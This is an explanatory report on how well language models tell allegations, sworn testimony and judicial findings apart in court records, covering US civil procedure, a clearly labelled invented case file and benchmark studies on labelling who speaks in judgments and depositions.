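# Can language models tell allegation, sworn testimony and judicial finding apart in legal records?

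## What a court record contains and how a statement gains or loses standing

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can partly distinguish between what a party alleges, what a witness swears to and what a court finds in the same legal record. But nobody appears to have published a test that measures this full ability across a complete case file. The evidence comes from narrower tests, many on models that newer ones have since replaced, and from mistakes that people caught in legal research tools and court filings.

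A court record contains the complaint that opens a lawsuit, the other side's answer, motions, transcripts, exhibits, orders, and sometimes a verdict, a judge's written decision or an appeal. The same sentence can appear in nearly all of these. "The company knew the guard was faulty" may be a plaintiff's accusation on one page, a witness's recollection on another and a judge's conclusion on a third. Its epistemic status, or standing, differs each time. Standing here means how far anyone has established the statement, who did so, and whether that still holds, though lawyers also use the word for the right to sue.

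US federal civil procedure is a good main case because so much of it is written down. According to the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* page, the rules took effect in 1938, govern civil cases in the federal trial courts and were last amended in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025* (2025) lists those amendments, which did not affect the rules on pleading, findings and judgment.

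### Allegation, testimony, finding and holding

An allegation is a statement of fact that a party makes but has not yet proved in a complaint, indictment or other pleading (a formal paper setting out a side's claims or defences). The University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)* reprints the relevant rules. Rule 8 requires "a short and plain statement of the claim". Under Rule 11, whoever signs a pleading certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its factual contentions have evidentiary support or are identified in the pleading as likely to have it after discovery, when the sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses. A lawyer may therefore properly allege something without yet having evidence for it. Rule 8 also lets a party plead alternative, even inconsistent, versions of events, so a complaint is not always a party's single settled account of what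 happened.

The defendant's answer then changes the standing of each allegation by admitting it, denying it, or pleading a lack of knowledge, which has the effect of a denial. An allegation the answer does not address counts as admitted, unless it concerns the amount of damages. Rule 10 lets a later pleading refer to an earlier one by paragraph number, so an entire admission may read "Admitted as to paragraph 14", which a reader cannot understand without the complaint.

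Sworn testimony is what a witness states under oath, whether at trial, in a deposition (recorded questioning before trial) or in an affidavit (a written sworn statement). Rule 43, in the University of Iowa's *Title VI. Trials (Rules 38-53)*, allows a solemn affirmation in place of the oath. Testimony is evidence and may be false. Two witnesses can swear to opposite things, and both statements remain testimony until someone with the authority to decide chooses between them.

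A judicial finding is a decision by a judge or other fact-finder that a factual proposition is or is not proved. When a judge tries a case without a jury, Rule 52 requires the court to "find the facts specially and state its conclusions of law separately". The conclusions of law contain the holding, which is what the court decides on a question of law. "The firm knew in June" is a finding, while "A firm that knows of a fault must warn its customers" is a holding. Lawyers blur the two in conversation ("the court held that the firm knew"), but appeal courts treat them differently. They may set aside a finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous", and they must give due regard to the trial judge's opportunity to judge the witnesses' credibility. LDF's *Memorandum from Chris to Guinier on Rule(52)a and Gingles*, a paper from a civil rights law organisation's archive, quotes the Supreme Court's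 explanation that conclusions of law get no such protection.

Courts outside the United States make the same separation. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built from 657 Chinese civil cases and defines "legal facts" as those that evidence has established and the judge has determined. It describes fact-finding and the application of law as the two main tasks of a trial in both civil-law and common-law countries. In one of the cases, a landlord and a restaurant tenant disagreed about when the tenant had moved out. The tenant submitted a chat record to prove a closing date of 31 May 2023, but the judge relied on the same record in finding that the tenant had not left before 7 July. A summary that repeated the tenant's description of the exhibit as fact would have contradicted the judge's finding.

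### Why the type of document does not settle status

Complaints often contain allegations, transcripts contain testimony and judicial opinions contain findings. The exceptions come mostly from procedural posture, meaning the stage a case has reached and the question before the court. Posture determines how to read the court's statements of fact.

Allegations are hardest to tell apart from findings in a ruling on a motion to dismiss. Under Rule 12(b)(6), a defendant can ask the court to end a case early because the complaint fails to state a claim. The judge must decide whether the alleged facts, if true, would entitle the plaintiff to anything. Justice Souter (2007), writing for the Supreme Court in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, said that judges assess a complaint as though its allegations were true, "even if doubtful in fact", and that a well-pleaded complaint may go forward even when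 a "savvy judge" thinks proof improbable. The resulting order, signed by a judge, may open with several pages of past-tense narrative that contain no findings. Rule 52 does not require findings on such a motion.

A court that assumes a complaint's allegations are true for the sake of a ruling need not assume all of them. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man whom federal officials detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001, alleged that the attorney general and the FBI director "knew of, condoned, and willfully and maliciously agreed to" his harsh confinement because of his religion, race or national origin. The Court refused to assume this because it was a bare conclusion. It did assume his more specific allegations, including that the two officials had approved the detention policy, but decided that these did not plausibly suggest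 a discriminatory purpose. The opinion also includes background from a Justice Department report, such as the number of people held on immigration charges (762). A reader therefore has to separate the allegations the Court assumed, the allegations it declined to assume, and background that came from neither party's pleading. Justice Kennedy's opinion sometimes signals the difference, as when it says that Iqbal's account could show misconduct "if proved". Such phrases help with attribution, which means deciding who asserts, assumes or relies on a proposition, but a judge need not repeat them in every sentence.

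Summary judgment comes later, usually after discovery, when the court decides whether a trial is needed. Under Rule 56, as given in the University of Iowa's *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)*, the court grants it when there is no genuine dispute about any material fact and the law favours the party asking. A judge may treat a fact as "undisputed for purposes of the motion" merely because one side failed to respond to it properly. The judge may also enter an order treating a fact as established in the case, which gives it much stronger standing. Both can appear in the same opinion in similar wording. A motion's title can also mislead, because if the parties present outside evidence on a 12(b)(6) motion and the judge does not exclude it, Rule 12(d) requires the judge to treat the motion as one for summary judgment.

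Rule 11 does not generally require plaintiffs to swear to the contents of a complaint, but some do. Such a complaint, called a verified complaint, is both an allegation and a sworn statement. The oath's value depends on what the plaintiff could know. Under Rule 56, an affidavit must be based on personal knowledge, and a customer who swears to what managers discussed inside a company will rarely have any.

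A defendant who never responds has denied nothing, so the court can treat the allegations as admitted and enter a default judgment without anyone weighing evidence. But Rule 55 also allows the judge to hold a hearing to "establish the truth of any allegation by evidence", and against the federal government the claimant must always produce evidence that satisfies the court. Only the order in the particular case will show whether the judge weighed evidence, and it may give little detail. Idaho's version of Rule 52, which the Idaho Supreme Court publishes, expressly excuses judges from stating findings when they give judgment by default.

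Juries explain their decisions even less. A general verdict states who won, so a reader can infer that the jury accepted enough to support that result, but not which witness it believed. Under Rule 49, the court can instead ask for a special verdict, with a written finding on each issue of fact. If the special verdict omits an issue, no party demands that the jury decide it, and the judge makes no finding either, the law treats the judge as having made an unwritten finding consistent with the judgment.

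Many cases end without a finding. Rule 41 allows the parties to close a case by signing a stipulation of dismissal, without a court order. The parties may settle without admitting anything, and the complaint stays in the file, still unproved. When a judge dismisses a case because the plaintiff failed to pursue it, the dismissal normally "operates as an adjudication on the merits". That phrase can mislead, because the judge may not have decided any disputed facts.

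A statement's status can also change without any change in its wording. *Memorandum from Hall to Liebman* describes a trial judge who adopted, almost verbatim, the findings of fact that the defendants' lawyers had proposed. By this account, which is itself a lawyer's, the judge's adoption turned sentences written as advocacy into the court's findings.

A finding can also lose its standing. The trial judge may amend it if a party files a motion within 28 days of judgment, or may take more testimony and make new findings. An appeal court may vacate (cancel) it. Rule 60 also allows a court to reopen a judgment that rested on an earlier judgment in another case if a court has since reversed or vacated the earlier one. The original text stays in the file and may carry no sign that the finding was changed or vacated.

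### An invented file: Rivera v. Northfield Tools

*Rivera v. Northfield Tools* is an invented case. Rivera, a carpenter, loses two fingers to a Northfield table saw in May 2022 and sues, claiming that the firm already knew the saw's guard was faulty. The claim depends on whether the firm learned of the fault before the injury, for example in March, or only afterwards, in June.

After *Iqbal*, a court might not assume that a bare assertion that "the firm knew" is true, so Rivera also pleads that a Northfield engineer reported the fault to her manager in March. Northfield moves to dismiss. Rule 12 requires that motion to come before the answer, so the judge rules on it before any testimony. In denying the motion, the judge writes, "Northfield knew of the defective guard in March 2022." The case then goes to trial without a jury.

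| Date | Event | Correct description of "the firm knew" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2023 | Rivera files the complaint | Rivera alleges that the firm knew in March 2022. |
| 2 May 2023 | The judge denies the motion to dismiss | The judge assumes March knowledge in order to test the complaint. It is still an allegation. |
| 15 May 2023 | Northfield files its answer | Rivera alleges March knowledge, and the firm denies it. |
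| 6 February 2024 | The engineer testifies | The engineer swears that she reported the fault in March. This is evidence of the firm's knowledge. |
| 7 February 2024 | Her manager testifies | The manager swears that he received no report. The testimony conflicts, and there is no finding. |
| 4 April 2024 | The judge issues findings | The judge finds that the firm knew only from June 2022, and that Rivera has not proved earlier knowledge. |
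| 20 March 2025 | An appeal court vacates that finding and sends the question back | No finding about when the firm knew is in force. The allegation, the denial and the testimony remain. |

Some of these descriptions establish less than they seem to. The engineer swears only that she made a report, and the fact-finder must decide whether to infer from it that the firm knew. The judge's finding in April 2024 does not imply that she lied, since the judge may have thought she was mistaken about the month or simply found her unpersuasive. The appeal ruling removes that finding but leaves open whether the firm knew in March.

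### Upgrade, downgrade and wrong-speaker errors

An upgrade error occurs when someone reports a statement as having higher standing than it has in the record. Citing the May 2023 order to say that "the court found Northfield knew in March" is an upgrade error. So is writing "Northfield knew in March" without giving the source, because that presents an accusation as a fact. An accurate sentence can also become an upgrade error over time. "The judge's finding is that the firm knew only from June" was accurate for nearly a year, but became an upgrade error on 20 March 2025.

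A downgrade error reports a statement with lower standing than the record gives it. In the summer of 2024, "Northfield maintains that it learned of the fault in June" would have reduced a judge's finding to a party's claim. A summary that attaches "allegedly" to everything avoids upgrade errors, but readers can't learn from it what the court decided. Downgrade errors are easy to forgive because cautious wording sounds responsible.

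A wrong-speaker error attributes a statement to the wrong actor. For example, a summary might report that the engineer testified there was no report in March, when her manager said so. If the summary attributes the manager's words to the judge, it makes both a wrong-speaker error and an upgrade error, and any scoring scheme has to handle that overlap.

Fabrication is a different fault, which a careful reader can catch by looking for the source document. If a summary describes an email of 9 March in which the engineer warned her manager about the guard, the reader can search the Rivera file and find no such email. That check doesn't catch an upgrade error, because the sentence about March knowledge does appear in the file, in a judge's genuine order. The reader has to know what kind of order it was to catch that error, and what happened afterwards to catch the outdated June finding.

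### What a language model has in front of it

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation, a small piece at a time. How well it can track whether a statement is an allegation, sworn testimony or a judicial finding depends partly on what the user, or the software around the model, supplies with the question.

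Sometimes the model receives the whole file. It then has everything it needs to answer correctly, so any mistake about March comes from the model. But a model can take in only so much text at once, long inputs cost more, and a large case can run to many thousands of pages. Many legal tools therefore search the record first and give the model only the fragments that seem to match. A search of the Rivera file for "Northfield knew March" would very likely return the judge's sentence from May 2023. It could easily miss the paragraph, pages earlier, where the judge explains that the order takes the allegations as true. It could also miss the appeal ruling if the appeal judges wrote only of "the finding in paragraph 31".

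A model's accuracy also depends on which part of the record it is given. Liu's team asked six models to predict how the court had ruled on each of the plaintiffs' claims, once from the parties' evidence and once from the facts as the judge found them. With the judge's facts instead of the evidence, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50.67% to 55.77% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 50.80% to 56.44%, while a small Chinese-language version of Llama 3.1 gained nothing. All of these models are now old. The figures also measure only how well the models predicted outcomes, not whether a model given both evidence and findings would have told them apart.

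Finally, a user may ask about the case without attaching any documents. The model can then draw only on what it retained from training, which may be nothing if the lawsuit is obscure. If the lawsuit is well known, the training data may still end too early. Data ending in December 2024 could include news reports of the June finding but not the appeal court's decision to vacate it three months after that cutoff.

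## How well models label who is speaking in a judgment

A model given the right page still has to work out whose statement each sentence reports. Researchers have studied this mostly on judgments, because a judge's written decision combines the parties' arguments, what the witnesses said, often a lower court's decision, and the court's own conclusions. In the usual experiment, lawyers or law students label each sentence with its rhetorical role, meaning its function in the judgment, such as "evidence" or "reasoning". Researchers then count how often a program picks the same label.

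### Cue, subject and object

Attribution theory, a branch of linguistics, deals with how wording shows whose claim a text reports. Walker, Pillaipakkamnatt and colleagues applied it to legal decisions in *Automatic Classification of Rhetorical Roles for Sentences* (2019). Their example is "The Board finds that the veteran currently has PTSD" (post-traumatic stress disorder). The attribution subject is "the Board", the actor who makes the claim. The attribution cue is "finds that", the words that signal a claim and show what kind it is. The attribution object is the claim, "the veteran currently has PTSD".

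If the sentence instead began "The veteran's wife testified that", the wording of the object would be the same, but the sentence would report testimony rather than a finding.

The U.S. Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans dissatisfied with a decision on their benefits. It decides the facts itself and must explain in writing which evidence it found persuasive and why. Its decisions therefore set out evidence, assessment and conclusion more explicitly than many courts do, which makes them a fairly easy first test. Walker and colleagues took 50 decisions from 2013 to 2017 on claims for PTSD. Pairs of trained law students labelled 6,153 sentences, and a law professor reviewed the labels. Of these sentences, 490 were findings, which state whether a condition of a legal rule has been met, and 2,419 were evidence sentences, which give the content of evidence such as testimony and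 medical records. Another 710 were reasoning sentences, in which the Board weighs the evidence to reach a finding. The rest included statements of legal rules and citations of authorities.

The team then read five of the decisions closely, wrote simple rules for spotting findings, and tried the rules on the other 45. One rule picked out any sentence containing "finds", "concludes" or "grants", and another picked out any containing "preponderance of the evidence" or "weight of the evidence". Other rules excluded general statements of law, which tend to mention "a veteran" where a finding has "the Veteran", or to contain words like "if" and "must determine".

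Verb tense was a major cue for telling findings from evidence. The Board writes "finds" when it makes a finding in the decision at hand. "Found" usually describes what somebody else found, such as a medical examiner who found signs of depression years earlier, so it points to evidence. This is one tribunal's habit, and it doesn't hold in every court. When an appeal court writes "the trial judge found", it is reporting a judicial finding.

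Together the rules picked out 241 sentences as findings, and 156 of them were, so precision (the share of picks that are right) was 0.647. The 45 decisions contained 358 findings, so recall (the share of real findings caught) was 0.436. Of the 85 false alarms, 68 were reasoning sentences, 12 were legal rules and only three were evidence, although the test included more than 2,200 evidence sentences.

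Rules based on a handful of cue words almost never mislabelled testimony as a finding, but they could not separate a judge's final conclusion from the steps towards it. In the Rivera case, "the court finds the engineer credible" would use the verb of a finding without deciding whether the firm knew. The rules also missed more than half of the findings, because many have no such cue. In one of the team's own examples, the subject is "the most probative evidence" and the verb is "fails to link". A lawyer reads that sentence as the Board's conclusion, even though it doesn't say that anyone found anything.

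Walker and colleagues thought that confusing findings with reasoning would do little harm in a search tool, since a lawyer looking for arguments about evidence may want both. They considered it much more serious in a tool that calculates how often an argument succeeds, because only the findings show whether it did.

### Why 96.8% accuracy can be a weak result

The team also trained three standard machine-learning programs on nine-tenths of the labelled sentences and tested them on the rest. The best one separated findings from everything else with 96.8% accuracy, but its recall on findings was 0.74, which means it missed about one in four. Another reached 93.4% accuracy and missed more than half of the findings. Accuracy could be high despite these misses because findings made up only about 8.5% of the sentences, so a program that answered "not a finding" every time would score 91.5%.

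For this reason most later studies report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The hand-written rules score 0.52 and the best trained program scores 0.79. When there are several categories, researchers often calculate F1 for each and take the plain average, called macro F1. A rare category then counts as much as a common one, so macro F1 drops if a model labels findings badly, even if it labels evidence well.

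Even these scores may be slightly too high, because the team drew its test sentences at random from the whole pool. A program could therefore train on part of a decision and be tested on the rest.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same sentences

Savelka (2023), in *Unlocking Practical Applications in Legal Domain*, gave the veterans' sentences to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, in batches of 50. The model received a one-sentence definition of each of five categories but no worked examples (a zero-shot set-up).

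Savelka published a full count of which labels the model confused. Of 2,416 evidence sentences, the model labelled 1,582 correctly, 654 as reasoning and 168 as findings. Labelling evidence as reasoning is a wrong-speaker error, because it credits the Board with a statement that came from a witness or a document. Labelling evidence as a finding is both a wrong-speaker error and an upgrade error. The model also labelled 33 of 485 findings as evidence, which is a downgrade error.

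The model upgraded evidence to findings and downgraded findings to evidence at almost identical rates, about 7% each. But the decisions contain five times as many evidence sentences as findings, so upgrades outnumber downgrades five to one. Nearly a third of the sentences the model labeled as findings (168 of 547) were evidence, so a database of the Board's findings built from its output would contain a lot of testimony and medical records.

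Later that year Savelka and Ashley (2023), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of large language models in zero-shot semantic annotation*, repeated the test with GPT-4 and compared it with RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that they trained on thousands of the labelled sentences. These are the F1 scores by category:

| Category | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), definitions only | GPT-4, definitions only | RoBERTa, trained on labelled sentences |
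|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Finding | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Reasoning | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Legal rule | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Citation | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The article's text also states that GPT-4 labelled 654 evidence sentences as reasoning. This cannot be right, because the article reports a recall of 0.84 for GPT-4 on evidence, which means it mislabelled fewer than 400 evidence sentences in total. The 654 is the same as the earlier GPT-3.5 count and was presumably copied from it.

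GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5 at recognising findings, but about a third of the sentences it labelled as findings were something else (a precision of 0.66). Reasoning was harder to recognise. Fewer than half of the sentences GPT-4 labelled as reasoning were correctly labelled, and even RoBERTa, despite all its training, reached a precision of only 0.72. Savelka and Ashley suggest that this category may need finer distinctions than a one-sentence definition can convey. Their definition covers both the Board's reasoning from the evidence and its view of how much the evidence proves, and judges often describe a medical report and assess it in the same sentence.

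The researchers also made the task harder for the GPT models by putting the sentences in random order, so a model usually could not see what came before or after the one it was labelling. Even a lawyer would struggle to label some of the sentences this way. But the test was easier in another respect, because it left out the 478 sentences that fitted none of the five categories, and the models never had to recognise that a sentence belonged to none of them. GPT-3.5 also did worse when it received more sentences at once. A version that accepts longer prompts, and was given more sentences in each, scored 0.57 overall, against 0.71 for the ordinary version.

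Training changed which errors the models made, as well as how many. One of the programs that Walker and colleagues trained labelled about 30% of reasoning sentences as evidence, but only about one evidence sentence in 200 as a finding. GPT-3.5 mostly made the opposite error, attributing evidence to the judge. This is probably because a trained program learns from its examples that evidence is the most common label and chooses it in unclear cases, while a model given only definitions has no information about how common each label is. RoBERTa scored well below GPT-3.5 after training on 100 labelled sentences, and well above it after training on 250.

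All of these GPT models are now several generations old. Their scores are useful mainly as a record of which distinctions were hard.

### Larger collections and newer models

For *LegalSeg*, Nigam, Dubey and colleagues (2025) built a far bigger collection of 7,120 judgments from the Indian Supreme Court and high courts, with nearly 1.5 million sentences. Ten law students labelled the sentences between April 2022 and October 2023, and senior experts settled disagreements. The seven labels are facts, issue, arguments of the petitioner, arguments of the respondent, reasoning, decision and none. Because each side has its own label, researchers can detect errors about who is speaking, which they could not do with the veterans' data. The team dropped judgments whose labels were incomplete or ambiguous, so some of the hardest documents may be missing.

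The best program on this collection was an older kind of neural network, not a large language model. It reads the sentences in order and learns which labels tend to follow which. It reached a macro F1 of 0.77 but an accuracy of only 0.62. An accuracy so far below the average recall implies that the program did worst on the common labels, yet Nigam and colleagues report that their models over-predicted common labels. Because these findings are hard to reconcile, the 0.77 deserves some caution.

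LLaMA-2-7B, the only chatbot-type language model in the study, scored a macro F1 of 0.09 and an accuracy of 0.39, even after training on the task. That is barely better than a program that always answers "none", which would score about 0.08 on macro F1 and 0.39 on accuracy because 39% of the test sentences have that label. But LLaMA-2-7B is a small model from 2023, so its failure is poor evidence about models in use today.

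A better guide to larger models comes from Hong Kong. Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HKJudge*, collected 4,000 criminal judgments from 1968 to 2024, 800 from each of five levels of court. Ten graduate students in legal linguistics gave the sentences one of 26 roles, after training until they matched a reference set more than 80% of the time. They finished in May 2026. On the tenth of the material that more than one of them labelled, their agreement was 0.8 on a scale called kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

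kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of sentences and would have agreed on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The commercial models in the study had no training on the Hong Kong labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best macro F1, at 0.724, and Claude Opus 4 had the best accuracy, at 77.2%. The difference between the two is well within the margin of error. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 0.709. The best open model, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 that the team trained on the task, scored 0.697. The lowest-scoring open model, an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 without that training, scored 0.586.

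GPT-4 scored close to two models that came out about two years later. The newer models may be no better at this sort of reading. All of the models may also have struggled with the same borderline sentences, on which the human labels are themselves unreliable. The published results don't show which explanation is right. Xuan and colleagues write that every model fell noticeably short of expert annotators, but they give no score for experts on the test sentences, and a kappa of 0.8 and a macro F1 of 0.72 are not on the same scale.

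*It Depends on the Task* (Sheth, Spanakis and van Dijck, 2026) is a useful comparison because its human labels look steadier. It covers 100 Dutch civil, criminal and administrative decisions and uses only four roles (material facts, submissions, judicial reasoning and the court's decision) plus "none". A law professor and a doctoral student in law went through eleven rounds of practice and discussion, then independently labelled 20 further decisions. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.799 to 0.962 depending on the role. Only one annotator labelled each of the 100 decisions in the collection itself.

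The best system in the Dutch study reached a macro F1 of only 0.681, despite fewer roles and high agreement between people on the labels. It used RobBERT, a small Dutch language model trained on the task. Three chatbot-type models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, prompted but not trained for the task, did worse. The result shows that small models struggle with the task even when people agree about the answers. The study did not test a large commercial model, so it does not show how one would do.

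The systems in the Dutch study did worst at labeling submissions, a role that covers the parties' positions and formal procedural steps. This is the most important category in the scheme for anyone worried about allegations passing as facts. The best complete system had an F1 of 0.58 on submissions, compared with 0.87 on the court's decision. No version of any system scored above 0.63 on submissions, and Sheth and colleagues advise human review for any task that depends on finding them.

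### What the surrounding text adds

The cue to who is speaking is often outside the sentence being labelled. A judge may write "counsel for the appellant made three points" and then state all three without mentioning counsel again. Nigam and colleagues gave the same model, already trained on Indian legal text, different amounts of context. Macro F1 was 0.49 with the sentence alone, 0.55 with the previous sentence added, and 0.58 with the previous two sentences added.

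The programs still confused the petitioner's arguments with the respondent's, and facts with reasoning. The two sides' arguments are hard to tell apart because opposing lawyers use the same vocabulary, and "he submitted that" doesn't show which side "he" is on unless the reader remembers which counsel was last named.

Section headings look like another promising source of help, since a sentence under "Assessment" ought to be the court's own. Sheth and colleagues tested this. From their training decisions they worked out how often each role occurs under each type of heading, and they added that to the model's own estimate:

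log P(role given sentence and heading) = log P(role given sentence) + λ × log P(role given heading) + a constant

P is probability, and λ sets how much weight the heading gets. The researchers chose the λ that worked best on a separate set of decisions. The gain was small, with macro F1 rising from 0.668 to 0.677 for the version of RobBERT that chose among all five labels at once.

An excerpt from one of their decisions shows why headings do not help more. The assessment section, where one would expect the judge's own view, includes the statement that a forced sale of a woman's home "would, under the given circumstances, constitute abuse of enforcement authority". The annotators labelled this as a party's submission. The only sign of that within the sentence is the conditional verb, but a reader can tell from the next sentence, "The court rules as follows," that the court had not yet begun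 to rule.

Without the headings, this version of RobBERT mislabelled about a third of the test sentences (502 of 1,502). In about 60% of those cases, it either gave a role to a sentence that had none or missed the role of one that did. In the other 40%, or about 13% of all the test sentences, it confused one role with another. The scores on the veterans' decisions don't measure how well GPT-4 separates sentences with a role from those without one, because that test excluded sentences without a role.

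### What "fact" means as a label

Most of these schemes have a category called "facts", which is easy to misread. In the Hong Kong collection, a Fact sentence reports information presented to the court without the court's own evaluation, not a fact that the court has found. Xuan and colleagues invite this confusion by describing their work in the title as interpreting what courts "find". Filtering the collection for "Fact" to get established facts would return 60% of all the labels in it, including criminal charges, defence claims and answers given in court.

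The finer labels inside this category are more helpful, and they come closer to the distinction between allegation, testimony and finding than anything else in these studies:

- "Charge" covers the offences that the prosecution brings, the nearest thing in a criminal case to the allegations in a complaint.
- "Argument" covers neutral reports of the contentions that an appellant or defendant puts forward.
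- "Assertion" covers claims by defendants, their lawyers or both sides, which may or may not be true.
- "Admission" covers a defendant's confession, guilty plea or other admission, whether the judge quotes or paraphrases it.
- "Answer" covers answers given at a hearing or another court event. It will catch much testimony, but the definition does not mention an oath.

A separate label within the court's reasoning covers the judge's conclusive statements about the case. Findings of fact would mostly get this label, along with every other conclusion the judge reaches along the way. When an appeal court recounts the earlier proceedings, the scheme puts the lower court's facts, reasoning and result under one label for previous information. A trial judge's finding can therefore get the same label as an allegation that the trial judge only described.

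Trained annotators found it hardest to separate admissions from assertions. Xuan and colleagues give the example of a Mr Wu, who "accepted" that the defendant had caused a witness to lose property but added that the defendant had kept none of it. This could be a lawyer's neutral statement or an admission on the defendant's behalf, depending partly on whether Mr Wu had authority to bind the defendant, which can't be determined from the word "accepted". The annotators sent such cases to senior experts. How the models handled them is unknown, because the published results include no scores for individual roles and no count of which roles the models confused.

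*MARRO* (Bambroo, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) uses seven roles to label the text of 150 judgments from the Indian Supreme Court and 50 from the UK Supreme Court. Both sides' arguments share one label, but lower courts' rulings have a separate label from the present court's ruling. That would help distinguish a lower court's finding from an appeal court's decision to overturn it. In UK judgments, each judge may write separately, so "the court" is not always a single speaker.

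Habernal, Faber and colleagues (2023), in *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions*, went furthest in treating the speaker as a separate question. They marked 15,205 passages of argument in 373 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and gave each passage two independent tags, one for the kind of argument and one for the actor: the court, the applicant, the state, a third party, or an earlier body whose arguments the court is merely reproducing. In principle any actor can make any kind of argument, so a program cannot identify the speaker from the kind of argument alone. One kind covers points that the parties do not contest, which lets the court move on without discussing them. This is close to the "undisputed" fact in a summary judgment ruling.

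Set beside the three categories that matter here, the schemes compare as follows.

| Decisions | Nearest label for a party's claim | Nearest label for sworn testimony | Nearest label for a finding of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| US veterans' appeals | None | Evidence (also covers documents) | Finding |
| Indian Supreme Court and high courts | Arguments of petitioner; arguments of respondent | None | None (facts or reasoning) |
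| Indian and UK supreme courts | Argument (both sides together) | None | None (facts or the court's reasoning) |
| Hong Kong criminal courts | Charge, argument, assertion or admission | Answer | The judge's conclusive statements |
| Dutch courts | Submissions (also covers procedural steps) | None | None (material facts or reasoning) |
| European Court of Human Rights | The applicant or the state as actor | None | None (the court as actor, for arguments only) |

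Only the veterans' scheme has a label reserved for findings of fact, and it has none for a party's claims. No scheme separates sworn testimony from other material. A model could therefore score perfectly on any of these collections without showing that it can tell allegation, testimony and finding apart.

### From labelled sentences to a case file

In a judgment, the judge has already done much of the labeling with phrases like "the appellant contends." A complaint has far fewer of these phrases because everything in it is the plaintiff's claim. High scores on judgments may therefore not carry over to pleadings or transcripts, where a model has to rely more on the type of document and the stage of the case to classify a statement.

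None of the six schemes has a label for a fact that a court assumes in order to decide a motion. The judge's sentence about March in the Rivera order would have to be labeled "facts" or "finding", and its wording could support a program's choice of "finding". Each collection also treats a judgment in isolation from earlier and later documents, so the label on a sentence can't change when a later court vacates the finding.

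Some sentences also report more than one speaker. Nigam and colleagues give an example in which one side's lawyer submits that certain job vacancies still exist and the state's lawyer denies it. The sentence is labelled only as the court's reasoning, although most of it reports what the two sides said. In the Hong Kong collection, about 2% of sentences have more than one label. Habernal and colleagues avoid part of the problem by marking passages of any length within a paragraph, so one sentence can be split between speakers.

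These studies also did not test current models, which may well do better, particularly when given a whole judgment instead of a shuffled batch of sentences. The most capable models tested, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and newer versions have replaced both. Most of the others were small enough to run on a single machine.

Labelling is also a different task from summarising. In these experiments, researchers asked for a sentence's role and gave the model a list of answers to choose from. A model summarising a case isn't asked for each statement's role, but it has to keep track of which statements are allegations, testimony or findings while it shortens and rephrases the text. It might correctly label "the firm knew in March" as a party's argument, but still leave out "Rivera alleges" to shorten a summary.

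## Tests on depositions, party claims and evidence before judgment

Depositions, complaints and exhibit lists contain no judicial findings, so a model makes an upgrade error if it presents a disputed event from one of them as settled.

### What counts as testimony in a deposition

A deposition transcript records a lawyer's questions and a witness's answers word for word, often over hundreds of pages. Only the witness is under oath. Suppose Rivera's lawyer asks the Northfield engineer in a pretrial deposition, "You told your manager in March that the guard was faulty, and he told you to keep quiet, correct?" She answers, "Yes, I told him." She has sworn that she reported the fault, but the claim that the manager told her to keep quiet is still only the lawyer's suggestion. A summary that includes that claim in her testimony contains both a wrong-speaker error and an upgrade error.

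A model can't avoid this by ignoring the questions. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), a study of cross-examinations in real criminal trials, includes an example in which a lawyer asks whether the witness is taking any medication and the witness replies, "Yes, sir." The witness has testified to taking medication, but almost all the words stating that fact are in the lawyer's question. Another answer in the example is a nod. Annotators saw up to ten earlier exchanges with each question and answer, plus a summary of what came before.

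Other lawyers may object, for instance because a question asks two things at once. Under Rule 30 of the federal rules, the transcript notes the objection and the witness normally answers anyway. A judge may not decide whether the answer is admissible until much later, if ever. If the witness or a party asks before the deposition ends, the witness also gets 30 days to review the transcript and sign a list of changes, with reasons. The original answer stays in the transcript, so if the engineer changes "March" to "May" on that list, a search tool may still return only the page that says "March".

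### Checking a deposition summary

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that helps lawyers check such summaries. A language model first extracts "nuggets" from the transcript, each a sentence that states one fact and cites the supporting page and line numbers. A model then compares the summary with the nuggets and scores each nugget as fully present (2), partly present (1) or missing (0). It also checks whether the summary's citations are accurate and sufficient.

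To help a lawyer choose between two summaries, the prototype shows which nuggets appear in both, in only one or in neither. It also helps a lawyer correct a single summary by showing omissions and poorly supported statements, with links to the transcript. In one example, a summary describes a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited passage supports the amount but doesn't mention life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient.

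Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public civil depositions, averaging about 3,760 lines each. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write summaries and Claude 3 Haiku to evaluate them, both now long out of date. They report no trial with lawyers and no figures for how often the nuggets or warnings are correct, so the work gives no evidence that the design reduces errors.

A nugget has a citation but no separate label for who supplied the fact. If the model wrongly extracts "the manager told her to keep quiet" from the lawyer's question, the cited page will contain those words, so the automatic check may accept the nugget. A lawyer who opens the page can catch the mistake.

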